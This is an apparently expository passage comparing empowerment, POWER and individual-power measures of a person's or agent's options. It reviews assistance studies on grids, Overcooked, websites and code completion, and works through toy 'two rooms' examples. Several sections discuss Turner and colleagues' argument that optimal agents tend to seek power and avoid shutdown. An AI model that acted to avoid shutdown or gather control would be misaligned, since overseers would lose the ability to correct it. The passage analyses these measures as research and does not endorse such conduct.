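| Head for place 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Head for the ditch | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Keep clear of the ditch | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Mutual information is highest, at about 1.02 bits, when the robot uses the first three behaviours equally often and never uses the fourth. The robot's final position helps identify which of the first three it used, but the fourth looks like a mixture of heading for place 1 and heading for place 2, so using it would lower the score. Yet the fourth is the best choice if the only goal is to keep the robot out of the ditch, and no mixture of the other three gets the risk of ending up there below 5%.

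A channel can always reach its capacity using no more inputs than it has outputs. A robot that maximises mutual information therefore never needs more skills than there are states, even if a larger number of policies are each optimal for some reward.

The paper's second, more favourable result is that the skills' average pattern of visits to states is the best starting point for learning if an adversary then chooses the reward. The proof assumes that adapting to the task carries a penalty, which grows as the robot's new pattern of visits moves further from the starting one. In the example, the average pattern gives each place one third of the visits. None of the four behaviours is more than 1.02 bits away from it, and any other starting pattern would be further from at least one of them.

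This makes precise the argument for counting states when nobody knows what the robot will have to do. But the adversary may choose any reward that depends on the state, including one for bending a knee to 11 degrees. Somebody who knows that nobody will ask for particular knee angles can choose a better starting point by preparing for the tasks people are likely to set, rather than for the worst case over all such rewards.

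## Assistants and language agents scored by empowerment

An assistant that helps a person without knowing their goal is like a robot that practises before anyone has set it a task. Several research groups have built assistants that try to raise a person's empowerment, or a quantity that is easier to calculate. The results are mostly good, which is evidence for counting reachable states, but few of the tests gave anyone much control over variables they didn't care about.

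### Moving blocks out of the way

In *AvE* (assistance via empowerment), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained an assistant on a reward with two parts. One covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and the other is the human's empowerment multiplied by a weight.

In their first test, a simulated person on a grid walks towards a goal square but is surrounded by blocks. The assistant can push the blocks one square at a time and doesn't know the goal. To score a situation, the assistant samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states, where an end state consists of the positions of the person and the blocks. The person can't move the blocks, so if only the person moves in these samples, the score depends on how many squares they can reach.

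Du and colleagues compared this with goal inference, in which the assistant keeps a list of candidate goals and uses the person's movements to judge which is likeliest. These are the results over 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre of the grid:

| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
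| Goal inference, two candidates, right one missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the goal square by mistake. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant got no further information and left the block where it was.

This is good evidence for keeping options open instead of acting on a guess. It is weaker evidence against weighting by goals, because that doesn't require a guess either. If every square is equally likely to be the goal, a goal-weighted measure ranks situations in the same order as a count of reachable states.

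The second test involved 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site between two flags. A copilot program could override their controls but couldn't see where the site was. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues substituted the variance of the lander's final position over 10 random continuations of the game. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. They also rated parts of the task as significantly easier with it. They reported more control too, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

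Unlike a count, variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Two distant positions give a much larger variance than a thousand positions within a millimetre. If room A's cities and room B's dial were both measured in metres travelled, variance would favour the cities. But somebody has to choose the units, and variance also rises when the outcomes are random. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes the noise is about the same everywhere.

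The copilot's performance also depended on the weight given to the bonus. In simulations, it performed best with a weight of 0.001, out of a range from 0.00001 to 10. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which Du and colleagues attribute to too much emphasis on stability. Hovering also keeps many positions within reach, although the player wants to reach only one of them, on the ground. The researchers avoided the problem by choosing a weight that led to successful landings, which required knowing what the players wanted.

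### Measuring the variety in what someone does

Du and colleagues' grid test needed a simulator in which to try out the person's possible moves. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn from observation alone. They define three measures of the choice available to another agent, the "leader":

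- **Discrete choice** is the number of states the leader can reach in n steps.
- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader normally behaves.
- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next action.

In one test by Franzmeyer and colleagues, a door separates the leader from an apple and is open only while the assistant stands on a switch. An assistant that maximises the leader's choice has a reason to stand there, because opening the door lets the leader visit more squares. Across three sets of environments, such assistants performed about as well as ones trained directly on the leader's reward, and sometimes better. The researchers also report cases where maximising choice led to worse behaviour.

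Empowerment subtracts H(S|A), which removes the contribution of noise, but entropic choice does not. The random display in room B would therefore add 10 bits to entropic choice, as would the dial if the person set it at random.

Measuring actual behaviour can also favour useless controls. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses better actions more often and equally good actions equally often. Suppose a leader in room A strongly wants to visit city 2 and takes that door 99% of the time. The entropy of its immediate choice is only 0.08 bits. A leader in room B that doesn't care about the dial chooses each of the 1,024 settings equally often, which gives the maximum entropy of 10 bits.

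The grid tests couldn't reveal this problem, because moving around was the main thing the leader could do and the apple was somewhere on the grid.

### Learned representations of future states

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use what they call effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's current action and the state a random number of steps later, summed over time with less weight on later steps. Like Reddy and colleagues' score for interfaces, it depends on how the person actually behaves.

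Three neural networks estimate this quantity. The first summarises the current state and the actions of both the person and the assistant. The second leaves out the person's action, and the third summarises a later state. Contrastive learning trains the networks to match the summary of each situation with the summary of what followed it. The assistant's reward is how much including the person's action improves this match.

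Myers and colleagues tested this method on the grid with up to 10 blocks. With two blocks, it did about as well as Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better, while Du and colleagues' method did worse than random.

They also used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. The assistant saw the kitchen as an image and played with a simulated human, which imitated recorded play, rather than a real person. Teams with the empowerment assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three kitchens, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 when the assistant acted at random. Teams with an assistant that inferred the human's reward scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2.

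Myers and colleagues argue that effective empowerment helps people reach the states they want, rather than all states. Whether it does depends on what people do with things they don't care about. If they ignore the dial, it adds nothing to effective empowerment. If they turn it at random, it can add up to 10 bits. The paper's mathematical result assumes Boltzmann-rational people, who would turn it at random.

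### The rewards that make counting right

This result connects effective empowerment to the reward people obtain. It needs an assumption about what they might want, which works as follows:

1. Assign each state s a number x(s) that is zero or more, so that the numbers for all |S| states add up to 1.
2. Treat every such list of numbers as equally likely. This is the flat Dirichlet distribution, with all of its parameters equal to 1.
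3. Turn the numbers into rewards by R(s) = (1 − γ) × x(s) − 1/|S|, where γ is a number just below 1 that determines how much later rewards count.

Myers and colleagues say these rewards average zero, but that would require multiplying 1/|S| by (1 − γ) as well. The difference is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which states a person prefers.

They also assume that every state can be reached and that γ is close enough to 1. The theorem then gives:

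√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here E is effective empowerment, J is the person's expected reward averaged over all the reward functions, β measures how consistently they choose better actions, and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward.

The rewards are spread evenly over the states, and this is the assumption under which counting is right. Suppose a person can choose any one of k states and stay there. Under the flat Dirichlet distribution, the largest x(s) available to them is, on average:

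(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) ÷ |S|

This depends only on how many states are available. In the two-rooms example, it is 1.5/|S| for room A's two cities and about 7.51/|S| for room B's 1,024 dial settings. For large k the sum is close to ln k + 0.58, so it grows with the logarithm of the count, as empowerment does.

Room B does better because, under the assumption, each dial setting is as likely as city 2 to be what the person wants most, even though few people have such tastes.

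Myers and colleagues say the argument can work for other reward distributions, but it generally needs a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want. Specifying that term would require the kind of information a goal distribution contains.

The proof also assumes that where the person ends up in the long run doesn't depend on their present state. This excludes situations like the hub, where anyone who enters a room stays there.

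Myers and colleagues give an example in which more options aren't better. A family that has a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having the child. Myers and colleagues also warn that somebody has to decide whose empowerment to raise. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that helping one user reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27–96% of randomly generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions.

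### Scoring language agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) apply effective empowerment to programs in which a language model chooses actions from a written description of its situation. They use it to measure the agent's own ability and hope it can replace some tests that require people to write tasks.

Their estimator, EELMA, uses a pretrained language model to convert each description and action into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small network reduces each embedding to 32 numbers. EELMA then compares predictions of the future with and without the agent's action, much as Myers and colleagues do.

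Song and colleagues first tested the empowerment estimator on two games. In one, the agent walked around a grid of boxes to reach a goal square. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it had to rearrange disks of different sizes on three rods. The estimates were close to values calculated directly from the recorded moves. They also rose and fell with reward as the researchers changed the model, its memory and its instructions. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

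In the puzzle, any of the 81 arrangements of four disks could be the goal, so none of the agent's control was irrelevant. On the grid, the goal was always a location, yet an agent shut in by movable boxes scored higher than one with an open route between fixed boxes. Song and colleagues explain that moving boxes gives the agent extra options. But an agent that only needs to reach a square has little use for most arrangements of boxes and has to use up moves getting out, so the result is a small experimental example of useless control adding to the score.

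They then tested three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3) in WebArena, a set of realistic websites with tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between estimated empowerment and discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes, on three of the four sites. The table shows these figures and the corresponding correlations with the plain success rate, both calculated from the published results:

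| Site | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shopping administration | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shopping | −0.11 | −0.99 |

On Reddit, o3 had the highest success rate, 17%, but the lowest empowerment. On the shopping site, the models' ranking by empowerment was the exact reverse of their ranking by success. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning about prices, not control of the website, limited performance there.

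Each correlation compares only three models. With so few, two unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.94, positive or negative, about a fifth of the time. The success rates were also low and close together, between 5% and 17%. These figures are therefore too weak to show whether empowerment correlates with success on websites.

Song and colleagues found better support in a separate experiment, where they removed the automatic login from the shopping administration site so that the agent had to find the username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory did this in 137 of 182 attempts. The average estimate was 0.365 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.127 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, but estimates for individual actions can be. An agent must log in to do almost anything on the site,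 so a measure that rises at that point is useful for monitoring, even if nobody knows the agent's goal.

### What text embeddings throw away

The same situation can have many descriptions. "The agent is at (2, 3)" and "the agent stands at position (2, 3)" are different strings, and a direct count treats them as different states. If every description is new, each state appears only once in the data, with one action, so the data contain no evidence of how another action would have changed the result.

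EELMA can avoid this in two ways. Pretrained embeddings already place texts with similar meanings close together. Training then favours information that helps match a situation with its future, which a random choice of words doesn't provide.

Song and colleagues tested this by having a small language model reword the descriptions. On the grid, the direct calculation had a typical error of 0.302 bits per state, while EELMA's was 0.048. In the Tower of Hanoi, the errors were 0.438 and 0.127. In another comparison, though, EELMA's average estimate for the reworded puzzle fell to 0.025 bits, against a correct value of 0.295. The two results are hard to reconcile because the average fell short of the correct value by more than the typical error. If the lower average is right, EELMA may have discarded real differences between positions along with differences in wording.

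The agent didn't control the rewording, so this test resembles the random display in room B more than the dial. Suppose instead that an agent writing a product description can choose among 1,024 phrasings with the same meaning. The phrasing stays on the page, so it helps match the agent's action with the future, and training rewards preserving it. The pretrained embedding may still represent the phrasings almost identically. If so, it removes an irrelevant variable before states are counted, but only because it learned in pretraining to treat those texts as similar.

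Using an embedding is therefore much like choosing a coarse sensor. It probably suits most web tasks, but it could fail to distinguish two passwords that differ in one character. Song and colleagues point out that more options don't always mean more power, since one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

### Knowing when to stop writing code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies empowerment to assistants that suggest code. These assistants often start well but continue past a point where the programmer wanted something else. The state is the program's text, and at each step the programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion and then continues writing, or finishes.

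Their method, Empower, uses programs that people have already written. It picks a random point in a program and decides how much of the following text the assistant should learn to supply:

1. A language model estimates the probability p of the next piece of text, given everything before it.
2. The rule lengthens the piece for as long as −log₂ p stays below a chosen threshold η.
3. The assistant trains on the longest piece that passes.

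Suppose the threshold is 1 bit, so p has to stay above 0.5, and the next four tokens (words or parts of words) have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. Their running product, p, is 0.9, 0.72, 0.65 and then 0.06, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop. Ellis and colleagues reason that predictable text gives the programmer little influence over the result. If the assistant writes it, the programmer sooner reaches a point where their choice matters.

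In a study with 18 programmers, 14 (78%) preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.031. The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the accepted characters.

Ellis and colleagues also used a language model as a simulated programmer on difficult coding problems. Empower raised its success rate by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning. People might accept suggestions more often just because the text is easy to predict, so the higher success rate is stronger evidence than the acceptance rate that the method helps.

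However, the rule measures how unpredictable a choice is, not how much it matters. Suppose the threshold is 4 bits, and the programmer has to choose between two equally common algorithms and also name a variable. If the text of each algorithm is otherwise predictable, choosing one takes about 1 bit, while choosing among 1,024 equally likely names takes 10 bits. The assistant would learn to choose the algorithm itself and leave the name to the programmer, although the name doesn't affect what the program does.

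Real variable names are more predictable than this, and algorithms differ in many tokens, so the rule will often stop in sensible places. Stopping too early also does little harm, since typing a name takes a second or two. The successful user study suggests that such mistakes weren't frequent or disruptive enough to outweigh the benefits, but it doesn't separate stops at real design decisions from stops at arbitrary names.

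### Would these tests have exposed useless controls?

The simplest environments had few irrelevant variables. In Du and colleagues' grid, the person could only walk, and any square might be the goal. Overcooked gives players more useless control, since exactly where they put an onion on a counter rarely matters. But the comparisons don't show how much such details contributed to the score.

Websites and program text contain far more irrelevant detail, such as sort orders, comments and spacing. But Song and colleagues compared models on the same sites, so every model had the same useless controls. How much each model used those controls could still affect its score, but their presence doesn't favour any model, just as giving both rooms a dial wouldn't change their ranking.

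The successes therefore support only the claim that counting works well when most of what a person can control is useful for some likely goal, or when the assistant can add useful control without removing any. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' board of switches shows that an assistant can go wrong when neither condition holds, but none of these studies varied the amount of useless control to see when that happens.

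Researchers could test this directly by adding a dial to the block-moving test and making the assistant choose between clearing a path and unlocking the dial. A person who can take five steps on an open grid has 5.93 bits of empowerment, while a trapped person with a working 64-setting dial has 6 bits, so an assistant that maximises ordinary empowerment should unlock the dial and leave the person trapped. Researchers could start with a two-setting dial and add settings until the person's success rate fell. With effective empowerment, they would also have to vary how often the simulated person plays with the dial, and observing real people would show which frequency is realistic.

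An equivalent test for language agents would use a text field whose wording stays on the page but affects no task. If EELMA's estimate rose when an agent could edit this field, the embedding would not be removing the irrelevant variable. For coding assistants, programmers could mark the choices they wanted to make themselves, and researchers could check whether the stopping rule leaves them those choices more often than the choice of variable names.

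## Random rewards on every state: a goal-weighted measure that still counts

A goal-weighted measure can still count control over a useless dial. If the goal distribution gives every state its own random reward, each dial setting is something somebody might want. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses rewards of this kind in POWER, the best-known goal-weighted measure.

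They wanted to know whether artificial agents with very different goals would tend to seek control over their surroundings, so they needed to define the ability to achieve goals in general. They were not designing a guide for an assistant.

### From rewards to POWER

Turner and colleagues describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function R represents a goal by giving each state a number, here between 0 and 1. The goal distribution is a probability distribution over reward functions. POWER then takes four steps:

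1. The agent collects the reward of each state it visits. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.
2. For each reward function, find the highest expected total the agent could collect from state s, over all policies.
3. Average these totals over the reward functions. Call the result V(s).
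4. Subtract the average reward of s itself and rescale:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (V(s) − average reward of s)

V(s) includes the reward of the agent's current state, which is subtracted because the agent receives it whatever it does. The remaining weights, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Rescaling makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future reward per step, for an agent that pursues each goal as well as possible. Like Kreps's sum over tastes, it takes the maximum separately for each goal and then averages.

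Turner and colleagues also give a practical reason to care about V(s). If an agent receives tasks from a known distribution, with enough free time between tasks to go anywhere, it does best by waiting in the state where V(s) is highest.

### The average of the best of n draws

For their main results, Turner and colleagues assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, which in the standard case is uniform between 0 and 1.

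If the agent can move straight to any one of n end states and stay there, its POWER is the average of the highest of n draws. A short argument gives the value for uniform rewards:

1. Let m be the highest of the n draws, and make one more draw.
2. The new draw is higher than m with probability 1 − m, because it is uniform.
3. All n + 1 draws are equally likely to be the highest, so the new one is the highest with probability 1/(n + 1).
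4. The average of 1 − m is therefore 1/(n + 1), and the average of m is n/(n + 1).

One end state gives 1/2, two give 2/3 and three give 3/4.

Turner and colleagues use these values to show the effect of discounting. One state leads immediately to a choice between two permanent end states, so its POWER is 2/3. Another leads to a one-step wait and then a choice among three, so its POWER is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4. The second state has higher POWER only if γ is above 2/3, so an agent that cares less about the future than that does better with two options now.

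### The two rooms under two reward distributions

Suppose that the person in the two-rooms example makes one choice, of a door or of a dial setting, and that the outcome then lasts forever. The discount rate no longer matters, and the rule gives POWER directly:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of end states | 2 | 1,024 |
| POWER, independent reward for each end state | 2/3 | 1024/1025 |
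| POWER, reward depends only on the city | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Both rows of POWER use the same rooms and formula, so the ranking reverses only because the goal distribution changes. If each state's reward is drawn independently, somebody may love being in city 1 with the dial at 500 and hate being there with the dial at 501. Room B then offers 1,024 chances of a high reward. If the reward depends only on the city, all 1,024 end states share one draw, and turning the dial can't raise the reward.

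Which room scores higher depends on whether the rewards of different dial settings vary separately, not on how common high rewards are. Suppose high rewards are more common, so that the probability of a reward below x is x² instead of x. The average of the best of n draws is then 2n/(2n + 1). With independent rewards, room A scores 4/5 and room B scores 2048/2049. With rewards that depend only on the city, room A scores 4/5 and room B scores 2/3. Both rankings are the same as with uniform rewards.

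Suppose we mix the two uniform cases, so that a share q of the reward functions are strange goals that treat every end state independently, and the rest depend only on the city. Room B, which has the dial, then scores higher once q exceeds about one third.

Independent rewards also favour the board of useless switches. Suppose the person has no time limit and γ is very close to 1, so the number of steps needed to reach a state hardly matters. Under the board policy, the person can choose any of 128 switch settings and keep it, which gives a POWER of about 128/129. Under the assistance policy, they can stay in the hub or enter one of four rooms, which gives a POWER of about 5/6. If rewards depend only on where the person is, the board policy has a POWER of 1/2 and the assistance policy still has 5/6.

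When the agent can choose any one of n permanent end states, its empowerment E is log₂ n, so POWER with independent uniform rewards is 2ᴱ/(2ᴱ + 1). Both measures rank such situations in the same order, but POWER levels off near 1, so they can favour different choices under uncertainty. Suppose a robot can send the person to room A, or take a gamble that leads to room B with probability p and otherwise to a room with only one possible outcome. Average empowerment favours the gamble once p exceeds 10%, while average POWER favours it only once p exceeds about a third.

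### Plans the agent can't find

POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that this gives some odd results. For example, the reader could follow a policy that buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They define a variant that uses the policies an agent would actually follow for each reward function.

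The paper's example has five permanent end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action in an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. Learning makes the agent more capable even though the world stays the same. It scores 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 once it can find all five.

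This variant discounts the peg board for a player who can't predict where the ball will land, but it doesn't discount room B's dial. The same is true of a version of empowerment that accounts for what people know.

### Bounding POWER by counts

The link with counting extends beyond a single choice. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, proves an upper bound on POWER with independent rewards. Let n₁ be the number of states the agent can reach in exactly one step, n₂ the number in exactly two, and so on. For uniform rewards, the bound is:

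POWER(s) ≤ (1 − γ) × (n₁/(n₁ + 1) + γ × n₂/(n₂ + 1) + γ² × n₃/(n₃ + 1) + …)

This is because, at each step, the agent can do no better than occupy the best state it could have reached by then. It usually does worse, because going to the best state at one step may put the best state at the next step out of reach.

Turner also shows when the two sides are equal in a deterministic world. At every step, the states the agent might be in must all lead to the same next states, or each must lead only to itself. Both rooms in the two-rooms example meet this condition, so the number of reachable states determines their POWER exactly.

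The thesis also proves a lower bound on POWER that doesn't depend on any count. With independent rewards, POWER is never less than the average reward of a single state, which is 1/2 in the uniform case. For γ between 0 and 1, POWER equals this minimum only when all policies lead to the same future.

With independent rewards, any choice that affects the future raises POWER above the minimum, even a choice of dial setting. When rewards depend only on the city, room B has 10 bits of empowerment but a POWER of 1/2, the same as for someone with no choice. Myers and colleagues' result about assistants also depends on how they spread possible rewards over the states.

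### Why Turner and colleagues reject empowerment

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is a better measure than empowerment because of how empowerment treats time. They can't be objecting that empowerment counts irrelevant variables, since POWER with independent rewards gives the dial so much credit.

Computing empowerment requires choosing a fixed number of steps to look ahead. The formula has no discount rate to weight later states. Empowerment also doesn't always approach a single value as the number of steps grows. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which a state's empowerment differs between even and odd numbers of steps. POWER does approach a limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1.

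The other example concerns control over the whole course of events. From each of two starting states, the agent passes through a black intermediate state and then reaches a red one. From the first starting state, the choice of black state restricts which red state comes next. From the second, the agent can choose the black and red states separately. If one black state and one red state each carry a reward of 1, and the agent can't visit both from the first starting state, it can collect both rewards only from the second. But empowerment is the same for both starting states at every horizon, because it measures control at only one moment at a time.

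The difference is easy to calculate in a small version with two black and two red states, where the agent stays forever in whichever red state it reaches. From the first starting point, each black state leads to a different red state, while from the second, the agent can move from either black state to either red state. The agent can reach two states after one step and two after two from both starting points, so its empowerment is 1 bit at any horizon. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 37/60, or about 0.62, at the first starting point and 2/3 at the second.

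Simple counts of reachable states also don't measure whether the agent can stay in a state. Turner and colleagues compare an agent that can spend only one step in a state with an agent that can remain in whichever of two states has the higher reward. Both agents may be able to reach the same states, but the second has more control.

These are good objections, but they have a remedy within information theory. Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could use the channel from actions to whole trajectories, with some restriction on the policies. In the small example, counting trajectories gives 1 bit at the first starting point and 2 bits at the second, as it should. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also count trajectories for the board of switches. There, counting trajectories instead of end states raises the useless board's score from 6 bits to 9. Fixing how empowerment treats time can therefore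 make the problem of irrelevant variables worse.

### Adding a log of past actions

Critics of POWER have raised the problem of irrelevant detail in a different form. Suppose a device records every action the agent takes, including failed attempts, and this log is part of the state but affects nothing else. Assume also that the world is deterministic and that the agent has the same number of actions, k, in every state. Then:

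1. Two different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, because their logs differ.
2. Each state therefore leads to k new states, each of those leads to another k, and so on without end.
3. With independent rewards, each of these states has its own draw, unrelated to all the others.
4. The agent faces the same branching future with the same distribution of rewards wherever it is, so every state has equal POWER.

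For the person in the hub, this removes the difference between locked and unlocked doors. They always have 12 actions: trying one of four doors, flipping one of seven switches, or waiting. Trying a locked door has no effect in the hub, but it adds a line to the log, and under independent rewards each new line counts as something a person might want. If γ is close to zero, so that only the next step matters, POWER is close to 12/13 under both policies.

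The same thing happens to empowerment if the agent's sensor can read the log. Empowerment over n steps is then always n × log₂ k bits, as in a computer simulation without noise.

The critics argue that a sufficiently detailed description of the real world could already contain such a log. If physical processes are deterministic and reversible, the present positions and speeds of all particles determine the past, so somebody with complete information could work out which actions the agent took, unless two actions change the world in exactly the same way. Independent rewards over such detailed states would give every state equal POWER.

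Defenders of POWER accept the calculation but deny that it exposes a fault in the measure. Adding the log while keeping rewards independent for every state changes the goals as well as the description. Keeping the original goals requires giving the same reward to all states that differ only in their logs. POWER then has the same values as before the log was added, and unlocked doors are valuable again.

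This reply is correct, and it applies equally to the dial. But accepting it means giving up the idea that independent rewards are a neutral starting point. A distribution that assigns rewards independently to each state in the original world is highly structured in the logged one, because none of its reward functions depend on the log. Someone has to choose the description of the world over which rewards are independent, and that choice determines which details can matter.

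The critics would prefer to weight each goal by how likely an agent is to have it, giving more weight to goals with short descriptions. This would exclude most goals that involve the log, because they require a long list of arbitrary preferences, but not all of them, because "make the first entry in the log a door" is a short description.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption, but say they couldn't have proved much of interest without it, because a suitably chosen distribution can favour any action. They suspect that more realistic goals, such as cleaning rooms, making coffee or creating a vaccine, would also favour keeping control, since a deactivated agent can't do any of these things. This is plausible for staying switched on, which is a means to many goals, but it doesn't extend to setting a disconnected dial, which is a means to none of them.

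### What fixes the state description?

A related objection is that POWER depends on how someone divides the world into states. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent could remain forever in any of eleven states, one of which represents being shut down. With independent rewards and γ close to 1, each of these states is equally likely to be the best, so ten elevenths of reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. But if the shutdown state were split into a million slightly different states, nearly all reward functions would favour some form of shutdown.

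Defenders reply that the division into states is a matter of fact once an agent exists. The agent's designers have decided what information it receives and which actions it can take, and those choices, together with how the environment behaves, determine the Markov decision process. In Pac-Man, for instance, an agent that receives the screen image sees one "game over" screen after a ghost catches it. Checking the agent's input would disprove the claim that this screen is really an enormous number of different states.

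They use a similar argument against treating a security camera as a log of actions. Once the agent is destroyed, it can't affect what the camera records, so staying intact still gives it more options. The imagined log differs because it keeps recording the agent's choices whatever happens to its body. The critics answer that one could imagine an agent that survives with its arms locked in a box while a detector still records the commands it sends. Defenders can agree that this agent still has some control, but only over the record.

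Taking the state description from the agent works well for predicting what a particular artificial agent will do. It is less useful to an assistant that measures a person's options, because no designer has written down a list of states for a person. The assistant's designer has to choose how much detail to include in its model of the person's world. Another designer could encode the same house differently, and independent rewards would then give the person's options a different score.

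A correct state description still has to distinguish the dial's 1,024 settings, because the person in room B can read all of them. Merging them into one state would give room B a POWER of 1/2, but the reason would be that nobody cares about the difference.

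## Counting goals instead of states: the individual power measure

POWER with independent rewards takes its goals from the state description. Heitzig and Potham's individual power instead uses a separate list of goals, each of which can cover many states. For example, "Be in city 1" is a single goal, even if the robot's world model distinguishes 1,024 states in which the person is in city 1.

Heitzig and Potham proposed the measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) as part of an objective for AI systems that serve many people at once. Their 2026 revision derives most of the formula from axioms. The system needs a list of possible goals, a model of how a person would act on each, and a model of how the world responds. Heitzig and Potham don't want it to guess what anyone currently wants, because people's goals change and their behaviour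 often fits several explanations.

### From goals to a score

A goal is a set of states, namely those in which the person has what they want. The 2026 version requires every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list. The person's capability C(s,g) to attain goal g from state s is:

- 1 if s already satisfies g
- 0 if s is a final state that doesn't satisfy g
- otherwise γ times the average capability in the next state, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, as in POWER

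Capability is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. Heitzig and Potham call this form a pragmatic choice, because their axioms allow others. Unlike POWER, which assumes the best possible plan, capability uses the robot's model of what the person would actually do, including mistakes.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ

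If the person can attain k goals with certainty and without delay, and no others, the power measure equals log₂ k. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 and rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give a sum of 2, which is 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 4 × ¼ = 1, which is 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would score 1 bit.

### What each axiom contributes

The 2026 derivation narrows down the formula in steps:

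1. Neutrality means that the score depends on how attainable the goals are, but not on which goal is which. "Be in city 2" and "have the dial at 7" are interchangeable.
2. Independence means that a goal with the same capability in two situations doesn't affect how they compare. Together with neutrality and a requirement that the score rise smoothly with each capability, this implies that the score depends only on a sum of f(C) over the goals, for some function f.
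3. Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing, so f(0) = 0.
4. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score, so f must curve upwards.
5. Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor, as a common delay does, never changes which situation ranks higher. This makes f a power, C^ζ.
6. Scores add up when a world consists of two parts that don't affect each other. This produces the logarithm.

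Suppose each goal combines a wish about the first part with a wish about the second. The chance of satisfying both is the product of the separate chances, so the sum over all combinations is the product of the two separate sums. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham called their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary".

The multiplication is exact only without discounting. If two goals are each one step away, a person who pursues both can still reach them in one step, so the joint capability is γ instead of the product γ². With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the scores differ from additivity by about 0.03 bits, and longer delays increase the error.

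Neutrality gives every goal equal weight, roughly as Pattanaik and Xu's no-choice axiom does for options. But it applies only once somebody has listed the goals, and the axioms provide almost no guidance on how to do that.

### The two rooms, with two lists of goals

If only the end states matter and delay doesn't, the two-rooms example gives:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual power, the two cities as goals | log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit | log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits |
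| Individual power, every end state as a goal | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 10 bits |

The exponent makes no difference here, because every capability is 0 or 1. The rule that every state must satisfy some goal doesn't change the ranking in the first row either. If room A is in neither city, the rule requires a goal such as "be in neither city", which raises room A's score to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and leaves room B's at 0.

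### What an independent dial adds

Additivity shows exactly when individual power ignores a dial. Suppose a dial works the same way wherever the person goes, and each goal combines a wish about the city with a wish about the dial. The dial then adds the logarithm of the sum over its own goals:

- If each of the 1,024 settings is a goal, the dial adds 10 bits.
- If the list distinguishes only the upper and lower halves of the dial, it adds 1 bit.
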